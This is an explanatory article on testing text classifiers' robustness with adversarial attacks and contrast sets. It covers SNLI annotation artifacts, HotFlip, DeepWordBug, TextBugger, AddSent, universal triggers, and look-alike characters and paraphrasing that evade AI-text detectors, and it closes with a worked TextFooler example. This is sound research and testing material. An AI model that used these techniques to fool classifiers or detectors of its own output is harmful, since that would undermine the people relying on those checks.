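# Adversarial attacks and contrast sets as two tests of a text classifier's robustness

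## Text classifiers and the two ways they fail under small edits

A text classifier is a model that assigns each text one of a fixed set of labels, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Adversarial attacks and contrast sets both test a classifier's robustness by changing a few words in a text with a known label and comparing the model's predictions before and after. In an adversarial attack, the tester searches for an edit that changes the prediction but not the correct label. A contrast set usually consists of edits that do change the correct label, and the tester checks whether the prediction changes too.

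The correct label, or *true label*, of a text is the one that competent human readers give it. Some papers call it the "gold label" or refer to a labelling oracle. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) prints an IMDb film review that calls the premise "promising" and the gags "copious", then complains that the film "fails miserably" to connect with its audience. Any reader would label this review negative. A sentiment classifier has to label the same text either "positive" or "negative". A classifier that merely counted cheerful words might well get this review wrong but would get plenty of others right, which makes such rules hard to notice.

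### What a held-out test set measures

Developers normally collect many labelled texts, train the model on most of them and hold the rest back. Accuracy is the share of the held-out texts that the model labels correctly, so it measures how well the model labels more texts of the same kind. Because both portions come from one collection, they share its oddities. If a word happens to appear mostly with one label in the training texts, it will do so in the held-out texts too, and a model that relies on that word will score well.

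Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, found film-review classifiers relying on words that correlate with the verdict but don't express it. They paid crowd workers to rewrite IMDb reviews so that the verdict flipped, with no unnecessary changes. Then they trained a linear model, which in effect adds up a weight for each word, on about 1,700 of the original reviews. It labelled 80% of the original test reviews correctly but only 51% of the rewritten ones, about what random guessing would achieve. The model gave large weights to words such as "romantic" (for positive) and "horror" (for negative), which do predict the verdict in the original reviews. But a worker who turns a bad review of a horror film into a good one has no reason to change the word "horror", so its weight still pushes the model towards a negative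 label.

BERT's accuracy fell much less on the same test, from 87.4% to 82.2%. BERT is a neural network that had already learned from a large body of general text before Kaushik and colleagues trained it on the reviews. They tentatively suggest that this earlier training included text in which the misleading patterns did not hold. The size of the weakness that a held-out score misses therefore depends on the model as well as the data.

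### The missing examples in SNLI

The best-known case comes from natural language inference, the task of judging how a first sentence, the *premise*, relates to a second, the *hypothesis*. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, "contradiction" if it is definitely false, and "neutral" if it might be true. Bowman and colleagues released the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, SNLI, in 2015, with about 550,000 such pairs. They showed crowd workers a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write three hypotheses, one for each label.

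A classifier can often label a hypothesis correctly without seeing its premise, even though the label is supposed to describe how the two relate. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, gave a simple classifier only the hypotheses, and it labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, independently found the same thing with a neural network, which reached 69.0%.

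The clues come from the shortcuts people take when writing many sentences quickly. Most of the photos show somebody doing something, and "sleeping" contradicts nearly any activity. Many show dogs, which probably explains why "cat" is so common in contradictions. The instructions may have contributed. Their example paired two dogs running through a field with the false caption that the pets are sitting on a couch, and "couch" also became a sign of contradiction.

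Each of these sentences has the right label, but hardly anyone wrote certain pairs, such as a photo of a sleeping man with the true statement that he is sleeping. Gardner and colleagues call this a *systematic gap*, meaning a kind of input that the collection process left out, so that a simple wrong rule scores well. They picture texts as points on a plane. The true *decision boundary*, which divides all possible inputs by label, may have many bends. If the collection contains no points in those bends, a much simpler line separates all the collected points, including the held-out ones.

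According to Gardner and colleagues, "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in SNLI's entailment examples. Poliak and colleagues found that 88% of the hypotheses with "sleeping" and 84% of those with "cat" were contradictions. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, counted a larger portion of the corpus and got 84% for "sleeping". These counts are consistent with the claim but don't quite settle it, because the remaining hypotheses are some mixture of neutral and entailment.

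A share of 84% is also stronger evidence for a common word than for a rare one. *Competency Problems* (2021) takes account of this with a z-statistic, which expresses how far a word departs from chance. SNLI has three labels in equal numbers, so a word that carried no information would occur with each label a third of the time. For a word that occurs *n* times, a share *p* of them with a given label, the standard formula is

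z = (p − 1/3) / √((1/3 × 2/3) / n)

In Proebsting and Poliak's counts, "sleeping" occurs 1,747 times, 84% of them in contradictions, which gives it a z-score of about 45. "Interacting" has a similar share, 85% in entailments, but occurs only 34 times, so its z-score is about 6. Even 6 is far beyond chance, and *Competency Problems* reports a very large number of words in SNLI with such ties to a label. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023) lists the words with the highest z-scores for contradiction, starting with "sleeping", "nobody" and "cat".

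Gururangan and colleagues also tested three leading models of the time that received both sentences. They split the test set into "easy" pairs, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" pairs, which it got wrong. The best of the three models scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. Guessing among the three labels would score about a third on the hard pairs, so the model was making some use of the premise, though less than its overall score suggested.

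Not every dataset has a gap this large. Poliak and colleagues examined ten inference datasets, and on four of them a hypothesis-only model did no better than guessing the most common label. The largest relative gains over guessing were on SNLI and its successor MultiNLI, where people had written the hypotheses specifically for the dataset. Hypotheses written by language models show the same weakness. Proebsting and Poliak gave the SNLI instructions to three models from 2023, GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral. A classifier correctly labelled between 86% and 96% of the machine-written examples from the hypothesis alone, compared with 72% of the human-written ones. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in the training set generated with GPT-4, which has about 134,000 pairs. These figures may overstate the problem in practice, because Proebsting and Poliak deliberately used unfiltered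 output, while most published datasets of this kind go through some quality control.

Small edits reveal when a classifier has learned the wrong rule. Kaushik and colleagues also had workers rewrite SNLI premises without changing the hypothesis, once for each of the two labels that the pair did not originally have. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis must give the same answer to the original and both rewrites. If that answer is right for the original, it is wrong for both rewrites; otherwise, it is right for exactly one of them. A classifier with 69% accuracy on the originals should therefore get (100 − 69) / 2 = 15.5% of the rewrites right, and the measured figure was 15.4%. BERT, which saw both sentences and was trained on the full training set, fell from 90.4% accuracy on the originals to 54.3% on the rewrites.

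### Two kinds of mistake

The hypothesis-only classifier fails because its answer stays put when the true label moves. The opposite mistake is to change the answer when the true label has stayed put. Suppose that a model labels the original text correctly and somebody then makes a small edit. There are four possible outcomes:

| | The model's answer stays the same | The model's answer changes |
|---|---|---|
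| The true label stays the same | Correct | Over-sensitivity |
| The true label changes | Over-invariance | Correct, provided the new answer is the new true label |

The condition in the last cell matters only when there are three or more labels, because a model can then switch from one wrong label to another. Edits like those in the first row are *label-preserving edits*, and edits like those in the second row are *label-changing edits*.

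*Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) illustrates both mistakes with one pair of questions from the website Quora. The task is to decide whether the questions are duplicates. One is "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" and the other asks for the main difference between digital and analog. BERT correctly labelled them duplicates, with 92.2% confidence. When Chen and colleagues replaced "digital" in the first question with "digitized", BERT showed over-sensitivity by switching to "non-duplicate" with 92.3% confidence, although the question still meant the same thing. When they instead replaced "difference" with "sameness", the first question asked for the opposite of the second, but BERT showed over-invariance by still answering "duplicate", now with 97.6% confidence.

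Let f(x) be the label a model predicts for a text x and O(x) the true label, and suppose the model classifies the original text correctly, so f(x) = O(x). An edited text x′ exposes over-sensitivity if f(x′) ≠ f(x) while O(x′) = O(x), and over-invariance if f(x′) = f(x) while O(x′) ≠ O(x). In both cases f(x′) ≠ O(x′), so accuracy on edited texts alone does not distinguish the two failures.

Researchers use several names for the pair. Chen and colleagues call the first kind of example "fickle" and the second "obstinate". Others use "sensitivity-based" and "invariance-based", or "over-sensitive" and "over-stable". Jia and Liang drew an early version of the distinction in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), calling image classifiers "overly sensitive" and reading-comprehension systems "overly stable".

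An attack usually tests for over-sensitivity, whereas a contrast set usually tests for over-invariance. For example, Gardner and colleagues rewrote the IMDb review so that the gags are "hilarious" and the film "creates a deep connection" with its audience. A model that still classifies it as negative is over-invariant, because it has missed a change that any reader would notice. They describe adversarial examples as "almost the methodological opposite" of contrast sets. The two differ partly in whether the edit changes the correct label and partly in how the edit is chosen. An attack searches for edits that fool one particular model, whereas experts write a contrast set without looking at any model's answers.

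Both sides have exceptions. Gardner and colleagues say only that their edits "typically" change the label, and Chen and colleagues found the "sameness" example with an attack that swaps in antonyms. Jia and Liang's own attack is harder to classify. They added a distracting sentence to the end of the paragraph that a question-answering system had to answer from. When asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, one system correctly answered John Elway. It changed its answer to Jeff Dean after they added a sentence about a quarterback of that name in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". Across sixteen systems, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the right answer, fell from 75% to 36%.

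Jia and Liang call this overstability because the system does not distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that merely shares words with it. But according to the table it is over-sensitivity, because the system's answer changed while the right answer stayed the same, and Gardner and colleagues cite the attack as an example of that kind. Both descriptions are defensible, since overstability describes how the system treats two sentences within the paragraph, while over-sensitivity describes how its answer changes when the paragraph is edited.

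### Where the two tests came from

Adversarial attacks took their present form in research on image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the change to an image that would most increase a network's error. They found changes that a person can hardly see but that made the network misclassify the image. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes adversarial examples as inputs with small but "intentionally worst-case" perturbations.

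People were trying to fool classifiers, including text classifiers, well before that. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of such attacks, dates the first work to 2004 and calls the usual starting date of 2014 a misconception. *"In vivo" spam filtering* describes how spammers distorted their messages to get past filters, which then began to strip out embedded punctuation and bogus HTML tags.

*Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) applies the newer kind of attack to film reviews, changing one word after another until the classifier mislabels the review. For the complaint "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night", replacing "I" with "Excellent" was enough. The result is barely English, though most readers would still take it for a complaint. The method does not carry over neatly from images, because faint noise cannot change what a photo shows,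 but a single word can drastically change the meaning of a paragraph, as Jia and Liang point out. Anyone attacking a text classifier therefore has to check that the edit has not changed the text's true label.

The idea behind contrast sets comes from linguistics. A *minimal pair* is two words with different meanings that differ in one sound, such as "pat" and "bat", which shows that speakers of the language treat the two sounds as distinct. Gardner and colleagues trace the term to a 1946 work by the linguist Kenneth Pike. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern applied a similar idea to computers in 2011 with the Winograd schema challenge. In its standard example, a trophy does not fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, where "it" refers to the trophy. Changing "big" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. Gardner and colleagues extended the pair to a set. They start from an example in an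 existing test set, the *pivot*, write one or more edited versions of it, and give the model credit for consistency only if it labels the pivot and every edited version correctly.

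## How attacks on text classifiers are classified

Researchers classify adversarial attacks by what the attacker knows about the model, which wrong answer the attacker wants, whether an edit has to work on one text or on many, and which unit of text it changes. These four distinctions are largely independent. For example, an attack that changes single letters may or may not need access to the model's internals. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019) also separate evasion attacks, which alter the input to a trained model and include adversarial examples, from poisoning attacks, which plant false examples in the training data.

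### The four axes

In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has the model itself and can compute its gradients, which estimate how a slight change in each part of the input would affect the output. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker can only submit texts and see the results. Those results can give attackers very different amounts of information, though surveys usually don't divide black-box attacks further. If the model returns a confidence score for each label, the attacker can see that an edit has lowered the right label's score from 95% to 70%, keep that edit and look for another. If the model returns only its final label, the attacker can't tell whether an edit has helped until the label changes.

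An attacker who cannot query a model has to find edits that fool another model and hope that they transfer to the target. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, measured this with classifiers of toxic comments. Their attack fooled a linear model on 92.3% of the comments that the model had classified correctly. The same edited comments fooled a convolutional network 28.6% of the time and an LSTM, which reads text in sequence, 32.3% of the time. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, found stronger transfer. Edits made against one LSTM lowered the accuracy of others from around 90% to between 20% and 50%. But these models differed only in how they represented words and whether they read the text in both directions, so an attacker would have to know roughly what kind of model to imitate.

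An *untargeted* attack aims for any wrong label, so it needs f(x′) ≠ f(x), where f(x) is again the model's label, while a *targeted* attack needs f(x′) = t for some label t chosen in advance. With only two labels, there is no difference. With four news topics, getting the model to label a World story as Sports is harder than getting it to choose any label other than World. Papers do not always distinguish the two kinds of attack. For example, Li and colleagues define their goal with a target label, but their algorithm stops as soon as the model's label is wrong.

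Most attacks search for a new edit for each text. A *universal* attack searches for a single edit, such as a fixed phrase, that causes errors on many texts, including ones the attacker has not seen. This search takes more work, but the attacker can then reuse the edit without further access to the model.

The last axis is the unit of text an attack changes. Character-level attacks misspell words. Word-level attacks, such as TextFooler, replace words, usually with near-synonyms. Sentence-level attacks add or rewrite sentences. Some attacks mix these levels. *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model* (Vijayaraghavan, 2019) describes a network that produces paraphrases and misspellings together.

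The unit also affects how an attacker can measure the size of an edit. An attack on an image can limit how much each pixel changes, but texts have no equally natural measure of distance. Gao and colleagues use edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. This works for misspellings but works poorly for paraphrases, which can change most of the letters in a sentence and keep its meaning.

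### Character-level attacks

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) presents a white-box attack on classifiers that read text letter by letter. The attack takes a text, its true label and the model's gradients, and returns the text with a few letters changed. The paper's model sorted news stories into World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology. It labelled a story about the Soweto township celebrating its 100th birthday "in a mood of optimism" as World, with 57% confidence. After the attack changed "mood" to "mooP", the model labelled the story Science/Technology, with 95% confidence.

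To find such a change, HotFlip uses the way the model stores letters. Each position in the text is a list with one entry for every symbol in the alphabet. The entry for the letter that is actually there is 1 and all the others are 0. Let J(x, y) be the model's loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the true label y. Replacing the letter a with the letter b lowers a's entry from 1 to 0 and raises b's entry from 0 to 1, so a first-order estimate of the change in the loss is

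∂J/∂x<sub>ij</sub><sup>(b)</sup> − ∂J/∂x<sub>ij</sub><sup>(a)</sup>

where x<sub>ij</sub><sup>(a)</sup> is the entry for a at the j-th letter of the i-th word. HotFlip chooses the position and the new letter that make this difference largest.

HotFlip is faster than testing every swap. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 symbols allows 200 × 69 = 13,800 swaps, and testing each one would mean running the model 13,800 times. HotFlip runs the model forwards once and backwards once to get every derivative in the formula. This is less accurate, because a derivative describes a very small change, whereas a swap moves two entries all the way between 0 and 1. For several edits in a row, HotFlip recomputes the derivatives after each one and uses a beam search, which keeps the ten most promising partly edited texts at every step. Insertions and deletions fit the same scheme, since inserting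 a letter amounts to changing that position and every later position in the word.

Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed HotFlip to change up to 10% of the characters in a story, but it needed only 4.2% on average. It succeeded on more than 90% of the stories even when they counted only mistakes that the model made with at least 90% confidence. They traced the weakness to how the model builds a word's representation from its letters. When "talk" became "taln", the closest words in the model's representation were "tall", "tale", "tales" and "talent", and "talk" was not among the top five.

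People coped much better. In a test with 600 stories, half of them edited, crowd workers' median accuracy was 87.5% on the original stories and 85.7% on the edited ones. One reason is that HotFlip rejects any swap that produces another word in the model's vocabulary, since that would be more likely to change the meaning. But this rule also means that every edit leaves a non-word, which a spell-checker can detect. Training the model on HotFlip's examples also helped, but the attack still succeeded 69.3% of the time, down from 98.2%.

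DeepWordBug, the attack by Gao and colleagues, needs only the model's scores. It takes a text and returns it with the most influential words misspelled. One way it finds those words is to replace each in turn with a marker for "unknown word" and record how far the score F drops:

R1S(x<sub>i</sub>) = F(x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>i</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub>) − F(x<sub>1</sub>, …, unknown, …, x<sub>n</sub>)

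Another way to choose which word to change is to compare the classifier's scores for the end of the text with and without the word. For "favorite" in "This is definitely my favorite restaurant", DeepWordBug subtracts the score for "restaurant" from the score for "favorite restaurant". It then swaps two neighbouring letters in the chosen word, or substitutes, deletes or inserts one.

The misspellings can be this crude because many models of the time had a fixed dictionary and treated everything outside it as the same unknown word. A reader recognises "Artsit" at once, but to such a model it is no closer to "artist" than to any other word. On a set of Yelp reviews, DeepWordBug cut an LSTM's accuracy from 95.9% to 34.5%. Misspelling randomly chosen words only cut it to 95.4%, so nearly all of the effect came from picking the right words. The attack could make up to 30 letter edits per text,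 which was a fairly generous limit. That was enough to misspell nearly a quarter of the words in a Yelp review of average length (130 words), and most of the words in the shorter news stories. The attack also worked on a convolutional network that took letters as input, cutting its accuracy from 95.3% to 42.8% on the same reviews.

More access to the model does not guarantee a stronger attack. When Gao and colleagues ranked the words by gradient instead, the LSTM still got 88.4% of the Yelp reviews right. They conclude that the gradient is a poor measure of a word's importance. A likely reason is that replacing a word with "unknown" is a large change, while a gradient estimates the effect of a small one. HotFlip uses gradients more effectively by choosing the new letter as well as the position with them, and by recomputing them after each edit.

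DeepWordBug can also exploit the kind of accidental pattern that made "sleeping" a sign of contradiction in SNLI. In the spam dataset that Gao and colleagues used, 70% of the unknown words were in spam. Misspelling words was therefore better at making an ordinary email look like spam than at doing the reverse.

An autocorrector undoes much of the damage from misspellings. In one experiment with a classifier that normally scored 88%, each of four kinds of misspelling brought accuracy below 15%. Running an autocorrector first restored it to 82% for inserted letters, 77% for swapped letters, 75% for substitutions and 62% for deletions. With two letters deleted from each chosen word, accuracy recovered only to 34%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four labels. Words missing two letters are also harder for people to read, so an attacker who uses them to get past the autocorrector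 may leave readers unable to understand the text.

TextBugger, from Li and colleagues, tries several edits to each important word and keeps the one that most reduces the model's confidence in the true label. For "foolish", the candidates include "f oolish", "folish", "fooilsh", "fo0lish" and the near-synonym "silly". The attack edits words in order of importance until the predicted label changes, but stops early if the text scores too low on an automatic measure of similarity to the original. It ranks the words by gradient if it has access to the model's gradients. Otherwise it finds the sentences that most support the current label and measures how much each word in them contributes to the score.

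Using the model's gradients, TextBugger succeeded against 94.8% of the toxic comments that an LSTM had classified correctly, changing about a tenth of the words. Using only the model's output scores, it had a success rate of 58.2% against a model that Li and colleagues had trained with fastText, an open-source library. A spell-checker halved that rate to 29.0%. The spell-checker corrected fewer than 10% of the whole-word replacements, because replacements such as "silly" are spelled correctly.

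Li and colleagues also asked crowd workers to label a sample of the texts. The workers gave 94.9% of the edited texts their original label, compared with 95.5% of the unedited ones. *ReinforceBug* (2021) nevertheless calls TextBugger's success rate an overestimate. In its experiments, TextBugger altered more than 59% of the words on average. It also altered nearly all the web addresses in a set of tweets, so the links would no longer work. *ReinforceBug* presents a rival attack, so its assessment is not neutral. Still, the gap between a tenth of the words and more than half suggests that the amount of editing TextBugger needs depends heavily on the model, the texts and the settings.

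Some attacks replace characters with look-alikes, so the text looks the same to a reader but the model receives different input. For example, the Latin letter "a" and the Cyrillic letter of the same shape have different numbers in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. *Modeling the Attack* (Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues, 2025) includes such substitutions, along with invisible characters, in its tests of a research classifier that labels texts as written by a person or by AI.

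Human readers can't help against these edits, but software can counter them through *normalisation*, which converts the text to a standard form before it reaches the model. A program can map look-alike characters to a single letter and remove non-printing characters, though it must be more careful with texts that mix alphabets for good reason. Teja and colleagues also measure how much normalisation changed the text and give these measurements to the classifier along with the text, because a large change may itself be a sign of tampering.

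### Sentence-level attacks

Jia and Liang's attack on question-answering systems, which adds a misleading sentence to the paragraph, comes in several versions. AddSent writes a few candidate sentences that resemble the question but concern something else and contain a fake answer, then tests them on the system and keeps the most damaging one. AddOneSent picks a candidate without testing any on the system. AddAny ignores grammar. It starts with ten common words and repeatedly replaces one of them with whichever word most reduces the system's confidence in the right answer.

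Each version of the attack takes a paragraph and a question and adds a sentence to the paragraph. An AddSent sentence has no spelling errors, but a careful reader can see that it does not answer the question. An AddAny sentence is easier to spot because it is usually gibberish.

Training on AddSent examples is a weak defence because the added sentence is always at the end, so a system could learn to ignore the last sentence. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts*, Huq and Pervin (2020) describe a variant, AddSentDiverse, which puts the sentence in random places and uses a wider range of fake answers. They report that models trained on it beat models trained on AddSent by an average of 24% in F1, the word-overlap score.

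Paraphrase attacks rewrite an existing sentence. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications*, Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) describe a network by Iyyer and colleagues that paraphrases a sentence into a chosen grammatical structure. It might turn "The plot is thin, but the actors are superb" into "Though the plot is thin, the actors are superb". A tester can generate several paraphrases and check whether the classifier labels any of them differently from the original, so the attack needs access only to the final label.

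Spell-checking and normalisation do little against a fluent paraphrase. A person has to check that the paraphrase keeps the original meaning, because paraphrasing software can drop a negation or shift the emphasis, in which case the classifier's new label may be correct. According to Alsmadi and colleagues, adding paraphrases to the training data can make a classifier more robust.

A universal trigger is a short sequence of words that causes errors in any text the attacker adds it to. Wallace and colleagues introduced the method in 2019. As Huq and Pervin describe it, the attacker chooses the trigger's length and then improves its words step by step, using gradients as HotFlip does but scoring each candidate on a batch of texts instead of one. The attack takes a collection of texts, a target label and a model, and produces a phrase that tends to push the model's predictions on similar texts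 towards the target label.

Longer triggers work better but are easier to notice. The search also does not require triggers to be grammatical, and Alsmadi and colleagues list grammatical triggers as a goal for future work. A human reader would therefore often notice a trigger, but a spell-checker may not, because the words can all be ordinary. Triggers also transfer to some extent between models, so an attacker could use one model's gradients to find a trigger and then use it on another model.

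Large language models have made rewriting much easier, because they can rephrase a whole passage on request without a specially built paraphrasing network. The new passage has the same meaning, though almost every sentence may have changed. Teja and colleagues cite several studies in which paraphrasing or similar rewriting sharply reduced the accuracy of AI-text detectors. They built their own detector from 1,087 news texts written by people and 14,131 generated by thirteen language models, and then edited the texts at the level of characters, words and sentences.

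Training the detector on edited texts made it resistant to misspellings but not to paraphrasing. With the threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 1% of the human-written texts, it caught only 48.8% of the AI-written ones, while the version that also measured the effect of normalisation caught 82.6%. These figures are rough because the tenth of the data that Teja and colleagues held back for testing contains only about 109 of the original human-written texts, so 1% of them is about one text. The language models also date from 2024 or earlier. It is unclear why normalisation should expose a good paraphrase, which has little to normalise.

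Detectors of AI-written text pose a further complication, because people cannot settle who wrote a text just by reading it, the way they can settle the verdict of a film review. A language model's output is still AI-written after another model paraphrases it, but if a person rewrites it thoroughly, the right label is less clear, and an apparent error by the detector may not be an error.

### Where the categories overlap

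Surveys often list the same attack under different units of text. Huq and Pervin list HotFlip as a multi-level attack, meaning one that combines several units. Alsmadi and colleagues list it under character-level, word-level and multi-level attacks, as does a separate survey, *Adversarial Machine Learning in Text Analysis and Generation* (Alsmadi, 2021). Huq and Pervin list universal triggers as multi-level attacks, but the other two surveys also list them as word-level attacks.

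This is partly because the surveys classify whole papers, and a paper can contain more than one attack. Ebrahimi and colleagues mostly changed letters, but they also tried HotFlip on a sentiment classifier that reads whole words. Nothing in the formula prevents a swap from "good" to "bad", which would change the true label, so they had to require the new word to have a similar meaning and the same part of speech. They also left very common words such as "the" alone. With these rules, HotFlip found only 41 successful edits, for 2% of the reviews that the model had classified correctly. A single entry for "HotFlip" doesn't show that the method was very effective on letters but rarely worked on words.

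An attack can also be hard to classify because it selects one unit of text and edits another. DeepWordBug ranks words and then changes letters within them, and Alsmadi and colleagues discuss it under both word-level and character-level attacks. TextBugger can replace whole words, but Huq and Pervin count it as a character-level attack.

The surveys do not agree on what a sentence-level attack is either. Huq and Pervin say that such attacks generally insert new sentences and that nobody has explored another approach, although their own list includes a method that generates new versions of a sentence. Alsmadi says that sentence-level attacks usually paraphrase. The two methods test quite different things, because insertion adds text without changing the original wording, while paraphrasing changes the wording but keeps the content.

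The other axes also cause problems, though fewer. Huq and Pervin write that nobody has yet introduced universal perturbations for text, although their survey describes universal triggers. Alsmadi and colleagues list the same paraphrase attack as black-box in their table of word-level attacks and as white-box in their table of sentence-level attacks.

Whether an edit preserves the label also depends on the task, and none of the four axes captures this. Teja and colleagues count replacing words with their antonyms as an attack on their detector. This is reasonable because changing "good" to "bad" does not affect who wrote the text. When the task is to classify the sentiment of a film review, the same edit could reverse the true label, in which case the classifier should change its answer.

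AddSent fits the scheme least well because it preserves the right answer but works on systems that miss a relevant difference. Huq and Pervin reproduce one of Jia and Liang's examples, a paragraph about Nikola Tesla's move to Prague with the question "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" If someone adds a sentence about another man who moved to Chicago in 1881, a system that misses the differences in person and year might answer "Chicago".

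A label-changing edit could expose the same weakness more directly. The tester could leave the added sentence in the paragraph and change the question from one about Tesla to one about the other man. A system that gave the same answer to both questions would be over-invariant.

The table classifies attacks by the kind of edit they make. HotFlip appears twice because it makes two kinds of edit. AddSent and AddOneSent have separate rows because they need different access to the model.

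| Attack | What the attacker needs from the model | Aim | Scope | Unit edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip on letters | Gradients | Any wrong label | One text | Character |
| HotFlip on words | Gradients | Any wrong label | One text | Word |
| DeepWordBug | Confidence scores | Any wrong label | One text | Character |
| TextBugger | Gradients or confidence scores | Any wrong label | One text | Mixture of character and word |
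| Look-alike characters | Nothing, unless a search chooses the letters | Any wrong label | One text | Character |
| AddSent | Final answers | Any wrong answer | One text | Sentence (added) |
| AddOneSent | Nothing | Any wrong answer | One text | Sentence (added) |
| Syntactic paraphrase | Final labels | Any wrong label | One text | Sentence (rewritten) |
| Universal trigger | Gradients, during the search only | A chosen label | Many texts | Short sequence of words (added) |
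| Rewriting by a language model | Nothing, or final labels to choose among versions | Any wrong label | One text | Sentence or whole passage (rewritten) |

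## How a word-substitution attack finds its edit

In a word-substitution attack, the attacker has to choose which words of a text to replace and with what. If a text has W words and each has T possible replacements, each word can take T + 1 forms, counting the original, so there are (T + 1)<sup>W</sup> − 1 edited texts. For a 20-word film review with three replacements per word, that is about 1.1 trillion. An attacker cannot try them all, but a good attack often fools the classifier after a few dozen or a few hundred attempts.

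### The four components

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland et al., 2020) presents a software library that builds attacks from four interchangeable components. The *goal function* determines whether an attack has succeeded, usually by checking that the predicted label is wrong. The *transformation* generates possible edits, such as replacing a word with a near-synonym. The *constraints* rule out edits that seem to change the meaning or break the grammar. The *search method* determines which of the remaining edits to test, and in what order. The library reproduces 16 published attacks this way, many of which share most of their components.

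These components amount to an optimisation problem. Let S(x) be the set of texts that the transformation can produce from x and that satisfy every constraint, and let F<sub>y</sub>(x′) be the probability that the model gives to the true label y for an edited text x′. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, score each edited text by

score(x′) = 1 − F<sub>y</sub>(x′)

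The attack searches S(x) for a text with as high a score as possible and stops as soon as f(x′) ≠ y. With two labels, this happens when F<sub>y</sub> drops below 0.5. With more labels, F<sub>y</sub> may have to fall further, because several wrong labels can share the rest of the probability.

A valid attack must also preserve the true label. No program can check this directly, so the attack relies on the constraints instead. Looser constraints give the search more texts to choose from and therefore a higher success rate, but some of the extra successes may be texts whose true label has changed.

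### TextFooler

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, which later papers often use as a point of comparison. It needs the classifier's confidence scores but not its gradients. Given a text and its true label, it works as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the probability of the true label falls. If a deletion changes the predicted label, add the rise in the new label's probability, which moves that word further up the ranking.
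2. Remove very common words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking, because replacing them tends to break the grammar.
3. For the highest-ranked word, look up the 50 nearest words in a set of word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar meanings close together. Keep those with a cosine similarity above 0.7, where 1 is the maximum.
4. Discard candidates that are a different part of speech. Put each remaining candidate into the sentence, and discard it if the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that represents whole sentences as lists of numbers, rates the new sentence as too different.
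5. Submit the remaining versions to the classifier. If any of them changes the label, return the one most similar to the original. Otherwise, keep the replacement that lowers the true label's probability most, and go back to step 3 with the next word.

If TextFooler runs out of words, the attack has failed.

Steps 3 and 4 are both meant to preserve the meaning. Ordinary word embeddings often place "good" near "bad" because the two words occur in similar sentences. Jin and colleagues therefore used embeddings that other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together, but even these produce some odd candidates. In a review that calls computer-animated faces "very expressive", TextFooler replaced "expressive" with "affective" when the sentence check was on and with "diction" when it was off.

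Jin and colleagues describe the sentence check as a comparison with the original text, but their pseudocode compares each new version with the one before it. If an implementation follows the pseudocode, several small changes could each pass the check but together take the text far from the original.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier gives the review "The acting is superb and the story moves quickly" a probability of 0.88 for "positive". The review and all the probabilities in this example are invented.

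| Text submitted to the classifier | P(positive) | Queries so far |
|---|---|---|
| The original review | 0.88 | 1 |
| "superb" deleted | 0.41 | 2 |
| "quickly" deleted | 0.79 | 3 |
| Each of the other seven words deleted in turn | 0.80 or more | 10 |
| "superb" replaced by each of three candidates | 0.69 for "splendid", the best | 13 |
| "splendid" kept, "quickly" replaced by "rapidly" | 0.46 | 14 |

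Deleting "superb" lowers the probability of "positive" by 0.47. The deletion also changes the label to "negative", so TextFooler adds the 0.47 rise in that label's probability, for an importance score of 0.94. "Quickly" ranks next, with a score of 0.09. TextFooler uses deletions only to measure importance, so it doesn't count the deletion of "superb" as a successful attack.

None of the three candidates for "superb" changes the label, so TextFooler keeps "splendid" and moves on to "quickly". Only one candidate for "quickly" passes the checks, "rapidly", and it brings the probability below 0.5. The attack returns "The acting is splendid and the story moves rapidly", which the classifier labels negative, after 14 queries (1 for the original sentence, 9 for the deletions and 4 for the candidates). Four of the deletion queries were unnecessary, because "the" (twice), "is" and "and" are too common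 for TextFooler to replace. An implementation that skipped these words when ranking would need only 10 queries.

In an example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler replaced only one word, changing "Perfect performance by the actor" to "Spotless performance by the actor". A BERT classifier's prediction changed from "positive" with 99% confidence to "negative" with 100% confidence.

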